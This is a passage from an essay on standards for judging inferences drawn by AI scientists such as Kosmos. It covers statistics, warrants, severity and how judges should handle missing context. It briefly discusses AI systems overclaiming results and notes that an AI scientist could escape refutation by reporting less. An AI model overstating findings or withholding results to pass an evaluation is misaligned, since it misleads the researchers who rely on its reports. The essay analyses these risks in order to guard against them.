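The p-value is then about 0.07. But Mitchener and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of warm mice. Their instructions to the expert list six, while their account of the experiment and the description they gave Kosmos list five, as do Kamal and colleagues. The context also doesn't specify what the ± means. The table shows how much the p-value depends on these details and on whether one uses Welch's test or the ordinary t-test, which assumes equal scatter in both groups.

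| Meaning of ± | Warm mice | p, ordinary t-test | p, Welch's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 6 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 5 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Standard error | 5 or 6 | Above 0.3 | About 0.35 |

If the figures were standard errors, the difference would be far from significant, which contradicts the context. A judge who assumes the context is correct should therefore conclude that the figures are standard deviations, but even then the result is borderline. Kosmos also runs an average of 166 data-analysis tasks on a dataset, so a few p-values near 0.05 will occur by chance.

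The rubric's ban on data analysis was meant to keep the expert's attention on the inference. A strict reader could apply it to every calculation, but subtracting 0.3063 from 0.3100 only works out what the two figures jointly imply, without testing either one. The expert was already doing this informally by noting that the control group was intermediate, so it would be odd to allow that observation and forbid the subtraction.

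Welch's test is less clearly acceptable, because it needs assumptions that the context doesn't supply and its answer can conflict with a result that the judge has to accept. An expert who refuted the claim because p was 0.07 would have been checking the analysis, since they would have overruled the statement that the difference was significant. Using the same calculation to estimate the uncertainty in the effect size seems legitimate, because a claim about adaptation depends on that size and the context doesn't state its uncertainty. A sensible rule would let judges calculate from the reported figures to interpret a result, but require them to flag any conflict with the context separately instead of counting it against the inference.

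Arithmetic on these summaries could not reveal a mistake in the underlying data. There is some reason to worry about one, because Kosmos appears to have mixed up some mice's values for this same PUFA-PC proportion in the warm group. Swapping values among the warm mice would not change their average or standard deviation, but swapping them with another group's values would.

### A claim the figures do support

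Kosmos could have kept its idea about adaptation by presenting it as a possibility to test. A version that follows from the given context would be:

"The polyunsaturated share of phosphatidylcholine was about one percentage point higher in cooled mice than in mice kept warm, with control mice in between. Adaptation to cold could cause a difference in this direction, but these results do not show that it did, or that a difference this small affects how membranes work."

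## What makes an inference from results reasonable?

The Kosmos rubric required a "logically reasonable inference", but Mitchener and colleagues didn't define the phrase, and reading it as deductive validity would be too strict. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists use several other standards, which can lead to different verdicts on the same claim.

Two versions of the invented blood-pressure trial help to compare possible standards. In the original, patients were randomly assigned to get the drug or not. In the new version, the 100 patients choose for themselves whether to take it, and 50 do. Both trials end with the same numbers (a gap of 6 mmHg, p = 0.014), and the AI scientist concludes from both, "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these." This inference is reasonable for the randomised trial but poor for the other, because people who choose to take a drug may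 also eat less salt or exercise more. A useful standard should distinguish between the two cases.

### Entailment

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, use this standard to grade the conclusions that AI agents write about medical questions. They compare each fact in a conclusion with a Cochrane review, in which experts have already weighed the evidence on the question. Their guidelines for annotators define three labels:

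- Supported: the review states or unambiguously entails the fact, "with no additional inference or assumptions required", and the two match in scope and certainty.
- Contradicted: the fact conflicts with the review, or overstates or overgeneralises it.
- Not Supported: the review doesn't address the fact, or a judge would need outside knowledge to settle it.

These definitions suit their task because a Cochrane review contains the experts' conclusions as well as the results, but a judge of interpretations has only the results. Under these definitions, "The drug lowers blood pressure in people like these" fails in both trials, because a reader has to assume that neither chance nor some other difference between the groups produced the gap. A strict judge could even choose Contradicted, since the claim generalises beyond the 100 patients. Kosmos's claim about betaine and carnosine, which the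 expert passed, would also fail, because a "metabolic program" doesn't appear in the results.

Nearly every interpretation would fail this way. The exceptions mostly rule something out. For instance, if the drug group's average is 138, the drug can't have brought everyone in the group below 130.

*SciLens* (2026), a system for checking claims against the tables and figures in scientific papers, uses a similar rule. It splits a claim into parts and returns Supported only if the evidence entails every central part. If a central part is missing or unclear, it returns Refuted. This rule is sensible for checking whether a sentence reports a table correctly. Applied to interpretations, it would refute the conclusions of both the randomised trial and the self-chosen one, so it wouldn't separate good inferences from bad ones.

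### The assumption behind the step

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin analysed arguments by what each part does, without requiring them to fit a logical form. His central idea is the warrant, the general assumption, often unstated, that justifies the step from a result to a claim. *GroundWork* (2026), which uses Toulmin's scheme to connect human and AI reasoning, lists six parts of an argument. The table shows these parts for the randomised trial.

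| Part | Randomised trial |
|---|---|
| Data (or grounds) | Average pressure was 6 mmHg lower in the drug group, p = 0.014 |
| Claim | The drug lowers blood pressure |
| Warrant | If chance decides who gets a treatment and the groups are otherwise treated alike, an unusually large gap is probably due to the treatment |
| Backing (support for the warrant) | The mathematics of random assignment, and long experience with trials |
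| Qualifier (a limit on the claim) | "In people like these" |
| Rebuttal (when the claim may not hold) | Unless, say, the patients who felt worst on the drug dropped out |

The trial in which people chose their own treatment needs a different warrant, which is that people who choose a drug are otherwise much like people who decline it. Few doctors would accept that. The scheme therefore distinguishes the two trials. It also helps a judge who accepts every number in the report, but rejects the warrant, explain exactly which assumption she rejects.

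Some rebuttals to an inference can themselves be answered. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for AI scientists, describes a reviewer who objects that two methods were tested under different conditions. The author replies with records showing that the reviewer had consulted an outdated protocol, which restores the original argument. A judge should likewise check whether the context already answers her objection. If the context includes a report that all 100 patients finished the trial, an objection about dropouts no longer applies.

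Toulmin's scheme doesn't specify how good a warrant has to be, and it is hard to write an acceptable one. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which two experts accepted 45.5% of the warrants written by people and 61.7% of those written by the language model GPT-4.

Mori and colleagues automated the whole process for peer reviews. One language model wrote the warrant linking each claim in a review to its evidence, and another rated the warrant's plausibility. On 50 reviews, the resulting score correlated at 0.82 with human ratings of how well the reviewers had backed up their claims, compared with 0.70 for a simpler score that only counted claims with evidence.

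A control weakens this evidence for rating warrants. When Mori and colleagues replaced the plausibility ratings with random numbers, the correlation was still 0.79. All these scores include the length of the review, and length alone had a correlation of 0.77. On a larger set of 509 reviews, the warrant score did better than the random one (0.27 against 0.19), but length alone did better than both (0.33). It is still sound for a judge to examine the warrant, but there is little evidence yet that a language model can do it for her.

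### Rival explanations

Scientists often defend a claim by arguing that it explains the results better than any alternative. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, a term that *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits to Gilbert Harman (1965). The reasoner compares hypotheses by criteria such as simplicity, scope and fit with background knowledge, then accepts the one that would, if true, best explain the evidence.

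In the randomised trial, the main alternative explanation for the 6 mmHg gap is chance, which is a poor explanation for a gap that size. In the trial where participants chose whether to take the drug, healthier habits explain the gap about as well as the drug does, so a careful judge would reject the claim that the drug caused it.

The best available explanation may still be poor. Suppose the AI scientist considers only chance and the drug as explanations for the result of the self-chosen trial. The drug is easily the better of the two, but only because healthier habits were left out. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this picking the best of a bad lot. Kosmos's claim about membranes had a similar weakness, because Kosmos did not consider the warm group's hot housing as an alternative to adaptation. A judge can guard against this by adding explanations of her own and by being willing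 to conclude that none is good enough.

Conclusions written by language models need particular care. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) argues that training rewards models for text that people find compelling, and so favours what Peter Lipton calls "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, over "likely" ones, which are probably true.

His experiments compared how often a model's actions worked with how often its explanations matched the measurements. In compiler optimisation, where the model could observe little of what happened inside the machine, its actions did better than its explanations by 31 percentage points. In tuning the settings of machine-learning models, where it could observe much more, its explanations did better by 30 points. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. Although there were only two tasks, and the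 95% interval for the 61-point swing between them runs from 33 to 91, the results are enough to show that a coherent explanation can be wrong about the cause.

### How far should a result move a belief?

Probability theory gives a more exact answer. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a result (the posterior odds) from the odds before it (the prior odds):

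$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not-claim})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

Suppose a doctor starts out 20% confident that the drug works. In the self-chosen trial, she thinks that significantly lower pressure in the drug group has a probability of 0.8 if the drug works and 0.5 if it doesn't, because of the healthier habits. Then

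$$0.25 \times \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.4$$

Odds of 0.4 correspond to a probability of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. The result is consistent with the claim, and the doctor would even expect it if the claim were true. But it has raised her belief by only nine percentage points, and she should still think the drug probably doesn't work.

In the randomised trial, a useless drug would produce a significant difference in its favour only about 2.5% of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05.

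| Trial | P(result) if the drug works | P(result) if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-chosen | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 20% | 29% |
| Randomised | 0.8 | 0.025 | 32 | 20% | 89% |

The probability of the result if the drug works is the same in both rows, so the whole difference comes from the next column. An author who checks only that the results fit her claim never looks at that column. "Consistent with" is a weak phrase for the same reason. A result can be equally consistent with a claim and its opposite, in which case the ratio is 1 and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind.

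The answer also depends on the prior. If only one in 50 such drugs works, even the randomised trial raises the doctor's belief only from 2% to 40%. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) makes the general point that in a field where false hypotheses greatly outnumber true ones, a significant result is more likely to be a false positive than a real effect. An AI scientist that tests dozens of hypotheses may well be working in such a field.

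But a judge of interpretations should pay more attention to the ratio than to the final belief. Suppose the AI scientist had ended its report on the trial with "Smoking damages the lungs." That claim is almost certainly true, but it isn't an inference from the trial's result, which is equally probable whether or not the claim is true. The prior still matters in extreme cases. If the "drug" were plain water and the doctor gave it one chance in 1,000 of working, a ratio of 32 would raise her belief to only about 3%. The result would support the claim that the water works, but asserting that claim would be unreasonable.

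In practice, judges rarely know any of these numbers. The 0.5 above is a guess, and a different guess would give a different answer. The 0.5 also combines every way the claim could be false, so a judge must list the rival explanations before she can estimate it.

### Would the result have looked different?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo judges an inference by the test behind it, without using priors. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. Under the formal definition in *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), a claim passes a test with severity if, with high probability, it would not have passed had it been false. If the claim would probably have passed even if it were false, the result gives no warrant for it.

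In the randomised trial we can calculate this. The observed difference was 6 mmHg, with a standard error of 2.4. The severity of the claim that the drug lowers pressure by more than $\mu$ is the probability of observing a smaller difference than 6 if the true effect were only $\mu$:

$$\text{SEV}(\text{effect} > \mu) = \Phi\left(\frac{6 - \mu}{2.4}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

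| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| The drug lowers pressure (by more than 0 mmHg) | 0.99 |
| It lowers pressure by more than 3 mmHg | 0.89 |
| It lowers pressure by more than 5 mmHg | 0.66 |
| It lowers pressure by more than 8 mmHg | 0.20 |

The same result can give strong support to a modest claim and almost none to an ambitious one. Knowing this helps a judge spot overclaiming, which often consists of moving from the modest claim to the ambitious one without new evidence.

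The trial in which people chose whether to take the drug has the same p-value, so the formula again gives 0.99. But the formula accounts only for chance error. If healthier people chose the drug, their blood pressure would probably have been lower even if the drug did nothing, and the claim would still have passed the test. *The Certainty Bound* points out that a test's severity depends on the specific error it probes, which a single ratio leaves out. A judge should name the ways the claim could be wrong and consider whether the results would have looked different in each case.

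Whether an inference is reasonable also depends on how the system found the result. If it made 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects was real, the probability that at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the report mentions only that comparison, its p-value looks the same as one from a single planned test.

Severity also has a weakness. It ignores how plausible a claim was beforehand, so the plain-water "drug" would also score 0.99 after a randomised trial with these numbers. Severity is still probably the best fit for the conditional judgement, because experts seldom agree on a prior but can usually discuss whether a result would have looked different if the claim were false. The expert who passed Kosmos's claim about betaine and carnosine reasoned much like this.

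### Stronger claims need more evidence

None of this fixes how severe is severe enough, and the answer presumably depends on what the author wants to assert. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, builds this into the standard. He describes evidence as "licensing" some claims and withholding a licence from others. Evidence $E$ licenses claim $C$ when the support it provides covers the support that the claim requires:

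$$E \Vdash C \iff \text{Sup}(E, C) \succeq \text{Req}(C)$$

Support for a claim has several dimensions, including how direct the test was, whether it was independent of the system that made the claim, and how large the effect was. Because these dimensions differ in kind, Li uses the symbol $\succeq$ to compare two profiles of support, and warns against treating a single score as a universal measure of evidence. A claim may be true even if the evidence doesn't justify it, and later evidence may remove a justification that was fair when an author relied on it.

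Li arranges claims on a ladder with seven levels. The examples in the last column apply it to the blood-pressure drug.

| Level | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, hypothesis | Plausible and consistent with the literature | The drug might lower blood pressure |
| L1, computational support | A model or simulation, with checks | A simulation suggests that it does |
| L2, internal experiment | A controlled experiment | It lowered pressure in this trial |
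| L3, replication | An independent group or dataset | It did so in a second trial elsewhere |
| L4, causal mechanism | Interventions and negative controls | It works by relaxing blood vessels |
| L5, general knowledge | Replication across many conditions | It works across ages and countries |
| L6, application | Safety and efficacy | Doctors can prescribe it |

When a claim is too strong, Li would have the author replace it with the strongest version the evidence supports, and state alongside it a stronger claim that the evidence doesn't support. One of his examples is Google's AI co-scientist, which proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia. "Discovered new treatments" is too strong. The evidence supports the claim that some of the proposed drugs acted against tumour cells in particular cell lines, and the "non-claim" is that anyone has shown them to work in patients.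 The same applies to titles and figures, which can imply an unsupported claim even when the evidence supports every sentence in the paper.

Li's account is a conceptual proposal, and he hasn't tested whether judges who use it reach better verdicts. Evidence also doesn't always follow the order of the ladder's levels. A randomised trial is an intervention with a control group, so it supplies part of what L4 requires before anyone has done the replication for L3. Li calls the ladder a template that each field has to adapt, so each field still has to decide how much evidence each level needs, which is the hardest part.

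*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers equate rigour with correct methods and neglect "interpretative rigour", which concerns whether the inferences drawn from findings are clear and well justified. In its example, an AI system scores highly on a benchmark of mathematical reasoning. One could conclude that the system solves textbook questions in linear algebra accurately, or that it reasons like a human expert. Both claims rest on the same score, but the second also needs a definition of "expert-level" and some reason to believe that the benchmark measures it.

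On one view, which follows earlier work on rigour, an interpretation needn't be the one other people would have reached independently, but it has to be credible given the evidence and stand up to scrutiny. A judge who would have interpreted a trial differently therefore has no reason to reject the claim until she finds an objection to it that can't be answered.

### What may the judge know?

The Kosmos rubric restricts judges to the context, but a judge who takes this literally can't apply any standard except perhaps entailment. A judge needs outside knowledge to recognise a bad warrant, to think of healthier habits as a rival explanation, or to guess how probable the result would be if the drug did nothing.

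Even judging whether a source entails a claim requires some outside knowledge. In one of Jung and colleagues' examples, an AI agent wrote that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis (inflammation of the nose and sinuses). The Cochrane review reported that people with colds did no better on antibiotics than on placebo. Two doctors marked the claim Supported. A language model used as a judge labelled it Not Supported, because the review named a different condition and described the outcome differently. Jung and colleagues count this as the model's mistake, and the doctors' verdict makes more medical sense. But the written guidelines excluded outside knowledge, which the doctors needed to treat the two descriptions as equivalent, so the model arguably followed the instructions more faithfully than they did.

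A workable rule would let the judge use her own knowledge to assess the argument, but not to supply supporting evidence that the AI scientist left out. She could use it to understand the terms, apply general principles such as the value of random assignment, and think of rival explanations.

Suppose an AI scientist reports a trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure, and concludes that "the drug prevents strokes". Any doctor knows that lowering blood pressure generally prevents strokes, and adding this to the trial result makes the claim much more plausible. But the support would then come largely from other trials, and the doctor would be supplying a premise that the AI scientist left out. If the AI scientist had written, "Lowering blood pressure generally prevents strokes, so this drug may prevent some", the judge could assess the inference from that premise, and someone else could check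 the premise against the literature.

This rule lets the judge use her knowledge more freely against a claim than for it, because whoever makes a claim should give the reasons for it. But an expert can always imagine some flaw, so an objection should count only if it is plausible enough that other people in the field would want an answer to it. For example, the objection that everyone in the control group might have started eating salty snacks halfway through the trial shouldn't count, because random assignment makes such a coincidence very improbable.

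Olteanu and colleagues want researchers to state and justify their background assumptions, but don't insist on any particular ones. It would help if judges did the same. If an expert writes down the warrant she relied on, a second expert who disagrees can see whether they differ about the biology or about the inference.

### When a model claims to be the state of the art

The problem looks much the same in machine learning, where researchers often claim that their model is "state of the art" because it has the highest average score across a set of tasks. In *Position*, Oh (2026) reports that more than 30% of papers at major AI conferences make such a claim in their abstracts. He argues that this score shows only that the model ranks first on average, whereas readers take "state of the art" to mean that it is better by a meaningful margin, is better on most tasks, and would still be better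 if a few tasks were removed.

An invented comparison shows how far apart these can be:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 74.0 |
| Model B | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 69.6 |

Model A has the highest average on this benchmark, but it loses on four of the five tasks and would rank second without Task 1. Concluding from the average that "Model A is better" is an interpretation of that result. It relies on the warrant that a model with a higher average is generally better, and the task scores in this table are an obvious rebuttal.

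Oh applied three checks to pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards:

- Size: the average gap between the models, divided by how much the gap varies from task to task, must exceed 0.2.
- Consistency: the model with the better average must win on more than 60% of tasks.
- Stability: reversing the ranking must require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for the language benchmark MMLU to 75% on one for time series forecasting. It was more than half on six of the ten leaderboards.

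These figures depend on Oh's thresholds, and failing one check is a weak reason to call a comparison fragile. A model can win on 58% of tasks and still fail the consistency check. But Oh still found many failures after varying the thresholds.

The gap at the top of the MMLU leaderboard is especially small, with the leading model's average only 0.08% better than the runner-up's. Under the likelihood standard, such a narrow lead is weak evidence that the leading model is better. If two models are equally good, each will come first about half the time. Coming first is therefore at most twice as probable if the model really is better (a likelihood ratio of 2), which would raise a 20% belief that it is better to no more than 33%. A large margin would be stronger evidence, because equally good models would rarely produce one.

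But the size of the gap alone isn't enough to judge whether an inference is reasonable. Oh found that a model with a narrow lead can keep its rank if it wins consistently across tasks, while a larger lead can disappear if it comes from a few unusual tasks. Judges therefore need the scores for each task, which many papers already include.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimated how likely each similar claim of outperformance in medical imaging was to be false. That probability exceeded 5% in a large share of papers, and small test sets made the problem worse.

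Oh recommends that authors write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report how often the model wins and by how much. He concedes that readers may still take "ranks first" as a claim of superiority. He suggests that reviewers check whether the wording matches the statistics in the paper, a check that requires no new experiments.

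## What should a judge do when context is missing?

A reviewer can check a "state of the art" claim only if the paper prints the scores behind the average. Judges of AI scientists often have less information than that. In the two examples that Mitchener and colleagues print, the context given for a Kosmos interpretation is one or two sentences long. How a judge should respond depends on what the context leaves out.

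### Four gaps

Suppose the AI scientist again concludes that the blood-pressure drug works, but the summary gives the difference of 6 mmHg without the number of patients. The judge then can't tell how easily chance could have produced that difference. With 50 people in each group the p-value is 0.014, but with 10 in each group and the same scatter it would be 0.28.

The reported results may also lack a comparison group. Suppose they include only a fall in blood pressure from 150 to 138 in the drug group. People join a blood pressure trial because a reading was high, and the next reading after an unusually high one tends to be lower even without treatment. If the control group also started at 150 and ended at 144, half of the fall in the drug group had nothing to do with the drug.

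Sometimes the judge lacks background knowledge even though the summary is complete. Suppose the drug raised average blood potassium from 4.2 to 4.9 mmol/L, and the AI scientist concludes that patients need no blood tests. A heart specialist would reject this immediately, because 4.9 is close to the upper limit of the normal range and many patients must be above the average. A statistician who doesn't know the normal range might not notice the problem.

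The last gap is a contrary result that somebody left out. For example, half the patients may also have worn a monitor for 24 hours, and those readings may have shown no difference between the groups. This is the most dangerous omission because the judge has no reason to suspect it. By contrast, she can see when a summary lacks a sample size or control group, and she can usually tell when she doesn't know enough about a subject.

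### "Not supported" and "contradicted"

When information is missing, the judge may find that the results don't support the claim, which is different from finding that they count against it. If nobody in the trial counted strokes, the results do little to support "The drug prevents strokes", but they don't make it less likely either. If the researchers had counted nine strokes in the drug group and two in the control group, the results would be evidence against the claim. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

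Fact-checking researchers have long distinguished these cases. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes the three labels in FEVER, a 2018 dataset of claims derived from Wikipedia: supported, refuted and not enough information. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) extended the task to science with SciFact, a set of about 1,400 expert-written claims paired with abstracts that support or refute them. Its successor, *SciFact-Open* (2022), applies "Not Enough Info" to every abstract that neither supports nor refutes a claim. The label applies only to that abstract, so another abstract may still support the same claim.

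Current systems mostly follow this pattern. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tells a language model to answer "Support" or "Contradict" only if the evidence clearly does so, and "Not Enough Evidence" if it establishes neither. Jung and colleagues also penalise contradictions separately when they score a medical conclusion. If $S$ of its $N$ facts are Supported and $C$ are Contradicted, the score for correctness is

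$$\frac{S}{N}\left(1 - \frac{C}{N}\right)$$

A conclusion with six supported facts out of ten scores 0.60 if the review doesn't address the other four, but 0.36 if the review contradicts them. Doctors labelled 129 facts for Jung and colleagues, marking 54 as Supported, 56 as Not Supported and 19 as Contradicted. A single label for failure would have grouped the 19 contradicted facts with the 56 that were merely unsupported.

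The difference can be even larger. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and a second model check the articles' claims against Wikipedia. For subjects that Wikipedia covers, the second model found support for 68.4% of the claims and evidence against 1.2%, and could not verify the remaining 30.5%. A two-way label would have made nearly a third of the claims look wrong, although Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted most of them.

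### Should the expert have answered Unsure?

In the Kosmos evaluation, experts could refute a data-analysis statement only if they had contrary results, but they could refute an interpretation if the context didn't support it. This difference may explain some of the gap between the scores for the two kinds of statement.

For interpretations, the rubric lists "missing key information" as a reason to answer Unsure. Yet the expert who refuted the "modest yet coherent" claim about membrane fats ended the explanation with "We just don't have enough information." That is close to the definition of Unsure. It also fits the definition of Refuted, because a claim with too little behind it isn't a reasonable inference from the context. The two verdicts overlap, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them. (Read literally, it is the *claim* that must be missing information, as when it mentions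 "this group" without specifying which. But Unsure also covers claims that an expert can't evaluate, and a thin context can cause that too.)

One argument for Refuted is that whoever makes a claim has to support it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* adopts this rule for checking claims against the literature. A claim starts out as not accepted, much as a statistician keeps the null hypothesis until there is strong enough evidence to reject it. The verdict is REFUTE if the evidence contradicts the claim or a thorough search finds no support, and UNCERTAIN if there is relevant evidence but it doesn't settle the matter. Another argument is that if missing information always led to Unsure, and evaluators left Unsure answers out of the score, an AI scientist could avoid refutation by reporting less.

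The argument for Unsure is that the evaluators may have caused the gap. They gave the expert the summary, and the AI scientist shouldn't lose marks because they left out a figure that its report contained. The burden-of-proof rule also depends on a thorough search. Failing to find support is informative only if we would expect to find it were the claim true, and we wouldn't expect two sentences to contain everything relevant.

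The same paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 406 molecular biology claims with only abstracts as evidence. When the model was given one expert-chosen abstract per claim, it matched the curators' labels only 60.3% of the time. With five abstracts from an automatic search, agreement fell to 52.2%. In both conditions the model answered REFUTE too often because it treated the absence of explicit support as grounds for refutation.

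Neither side is right in every case. The fair verdict depends on where the missing information is:

| Where the information is | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| In the AI scientist's report, but not in the summary | Answer Unsure, get the information and judge again |
| In the dataset, but the AI scientist never reported it | Mark the claim unsupported, since the AI scientist should have reported it |
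| Nowhere, because the experiment didn't measure it | Mark the claim unsupported, since no analysis of these data could help |
| In textbooks or papers the judge doesn't know | Look it up, or pass the claim to someone who knows the field |

The report on the cooled mice presumably lacked the separate fatty-acid figures that the expert wanted, since the expert had to read the report before judging it and would have used them. Kosmos needed to supply those figures to support its claim that the shift could help cells make protective molecules. "Unsupported" is the right verdict on that part of the claim. "Refuted" is acceptable only if readers understand that it can also mean "unsupported".

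A rule from fact-checking would make the meaning clearer. The annotation form in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) first asks whether the evidence is empty, unintelligible or irrelevant. Annotators who then choose "refuted" have to copy the text that justifies it, if that text is available. On the membrane claim, the expert could have copied the control group's intermediate value as evidence against an adaptation to cold, but would have had nothing to copy for the protective molecules.

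### A result missing from the context

The interpretation that passed may have had a more serious gap. Its context described betaine and carnosine as "strongly coupled" but omitted the Kosmos statement that their correlation fell from 0.910 to 0.744 and lost significance after adjustment for D-xylitol.

The omission matters most if that statement and the interpretation come from the same report. They probably do, but the paper doesn't confirm it. A Kosmos run produces three or four reports, and the printed examples aren't labeled by report. However, both statements concern the same two molecules and fit the experiment on cooled mice. The evaluation also covered only three reports, and at least one was apparently about something else, since another printed statement concerns peptides studied in breast cancer and heart tissue.

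To control for D-xylitol, an analyst removes the variation in betaine and carnosine that tracks D-xylitol, and correlates what remains. With $b$, $c$ and $x$ for the three substances, the adjusted correlation is

$$r_{bc \cdot x} = \frac{r_{bc} - r_{bx}\,r_{cx}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{bx}^2)(1 - r_{cx}^2)}}$$

The paper doesn't give the correlations with D-xylitol, but if they were equal, each would have to be about 0.81 to reduce 0.910 to 0.744. So mice with more betaine and carnosine probably tended to have more D-xylitol.

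These results don't show that the coupling vanished. The adjusted correlation was 0.744, but with only six mice it would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.98, which includes both no correlation and a nearly perfect one. With 20 mice, the same correlation would have had a p-value below 0.001.

Whether the drop counts against Kosmos's interpretation depends on why D-xylitol varies. If cold raises all three substances as part of one response, adjusting for D-xylitol removes some of the effect Kosmos was describing, so we would expect a drop. Alternatively, some brain samples may have been more concentrated than others, which would make all three substances rise and fall together for no biological reason. But uneven concentration should have produced a similar coupling in the mice kept warm, and according to the context it occurred only in the cooled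 ones.

An expert who knew about the adjustment could therefore still have accepted the claim that the coupling depends on temperature. The claim of a metabolic "program" linking betaine and carnosine would have been harder to accept, because a third substance might account for much of the link. The expert's explanation doesn't mention D-xylitol, so it is unclear whether the expert noticed it.

Nothing in the context was false, since 0.910 is a strong correlation. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, adds a "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label to the usual three, partly to cover a similar problem, where claims are technically true but mislead because they leave out important context. In the Kosmos evaluation, the omission was in the evidence given to the judge and may well have been accidental. The D-xylitol statement was also rated Supported, so Kosmos got credit both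 for reporting the qualification and for an interpretation that ignored it.

The judge can't fill in the missing context herself, because she doesn't know what to ask for. Before she starts, someone who has the full report should search it for other results on the same variables and give her any that might weaken the claim.

### Interpretation inside the context

A context can also contain too much. In the membrane example, the expert had to assume an interpretation ("consistent with a strategic adaptation") as well as the results.

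The context for the betaine claim, that hypothermia "made them strongly coupled", has the same problem in a less obvious form. The data could show that the two molecules correlated in cooled mice and not in the others, but "made" implies that the cold caused the correlation. Kosmos's claim was that the coupling depended on temperature and not on neuronal activation alone. A judge who assumes that the cold caused the coupling has already assumed most of that claim, and could mark it Supported without thinking about the experiment. The expert didn't do this, but another judge might have.

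The judge should assume only the parts of a context that a new analysis of the data could settle, which is the same test used to separate results from interpretations in a report. A neutral version of the betaine context would be: "Betaine and carnosine were higher in the cooled mice than in either other group. They were strongly correlated in the cooled mice (r = 0.910, or 0.744 after adjustment for D-xylitol) but not in the others." Adding the correlations for the other two groups would improve it. Evaluators who rewrite a context this way should keep the original wording, because they could introduce their own slant.

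### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep Unsure as a final verdict. This is honest, but judges don't always use such a verdict correctly. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a fact-checking system built on a small language model and examined 34 claims that the system had labelled "not enough information" even though they had a definite answer. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those and reached a definite verdict on the other 18, but automatic rules for checking its answers overturned those verdicts. In one case, the model reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but entered "supported" by mistake. A rule found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

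An Unsure verdict from a language model is thus weak evidence that anything was missing. Models also have trouble recognising real gaps. Pavlíček and colleagues cite an earlier AVeriTeC competition in which no system scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Such claims are rare in the data, so it is hard to train or test models on them. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related competition on claims with images, in which 6% of the 352 test claims (about 21) lacked enough evidence and 2% (about 7) had conflicting evidence.

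Human judges could make an Unsure verdict more informative by writing down what would settle the question. They could also judge long claims in parts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil and Serpedin, 2026) splits a scientific claim into minimal conditions and checks each against the evidence before deciding whether to support the claim, refute it or abstain. If an expert had done this with the membrane claim, the missing data on protective molecules would have affected only the part about those molecules, and the expert could have recorded the objections to the adaptation separately.

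A second remedy is to add context and ask again, as Mitchener and colleagues did with their Unsure answers. This works well when the missing figure exists, but it treats experts unequally if only Unsure answers qualify. If two experts both find that a claim lacks information, but one answers Unsure and the other Refuted, only the first gets more information and may change her mind. A fairer procedure would supply the missing information whenever an expert cites a gap, whatever the verdict, and publish the verdicts from before and after.

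Evaluators can also report a range. Suppose experts judge 19 interpretations and mark nine Supported, six Refuted and four Unsure. The share that passes then depends on how the evaluators treat the four:

| Treatment of the four Unsure answers | Share supported |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 9/19 = 47% |
| Leave them out | 9/15 = 60% |
| Count them as passes | 13/19 = 68% |

Leaving out the unclear claims assumes that they would pass about as often as the clear ones. In Saeed and Razniewski's data, leaving out the unverifiable claims would raise the share supported from 68% to about 98%. The range of 47% to 68% does not depend on this assumption, because it covers every way the four answers could turn out.

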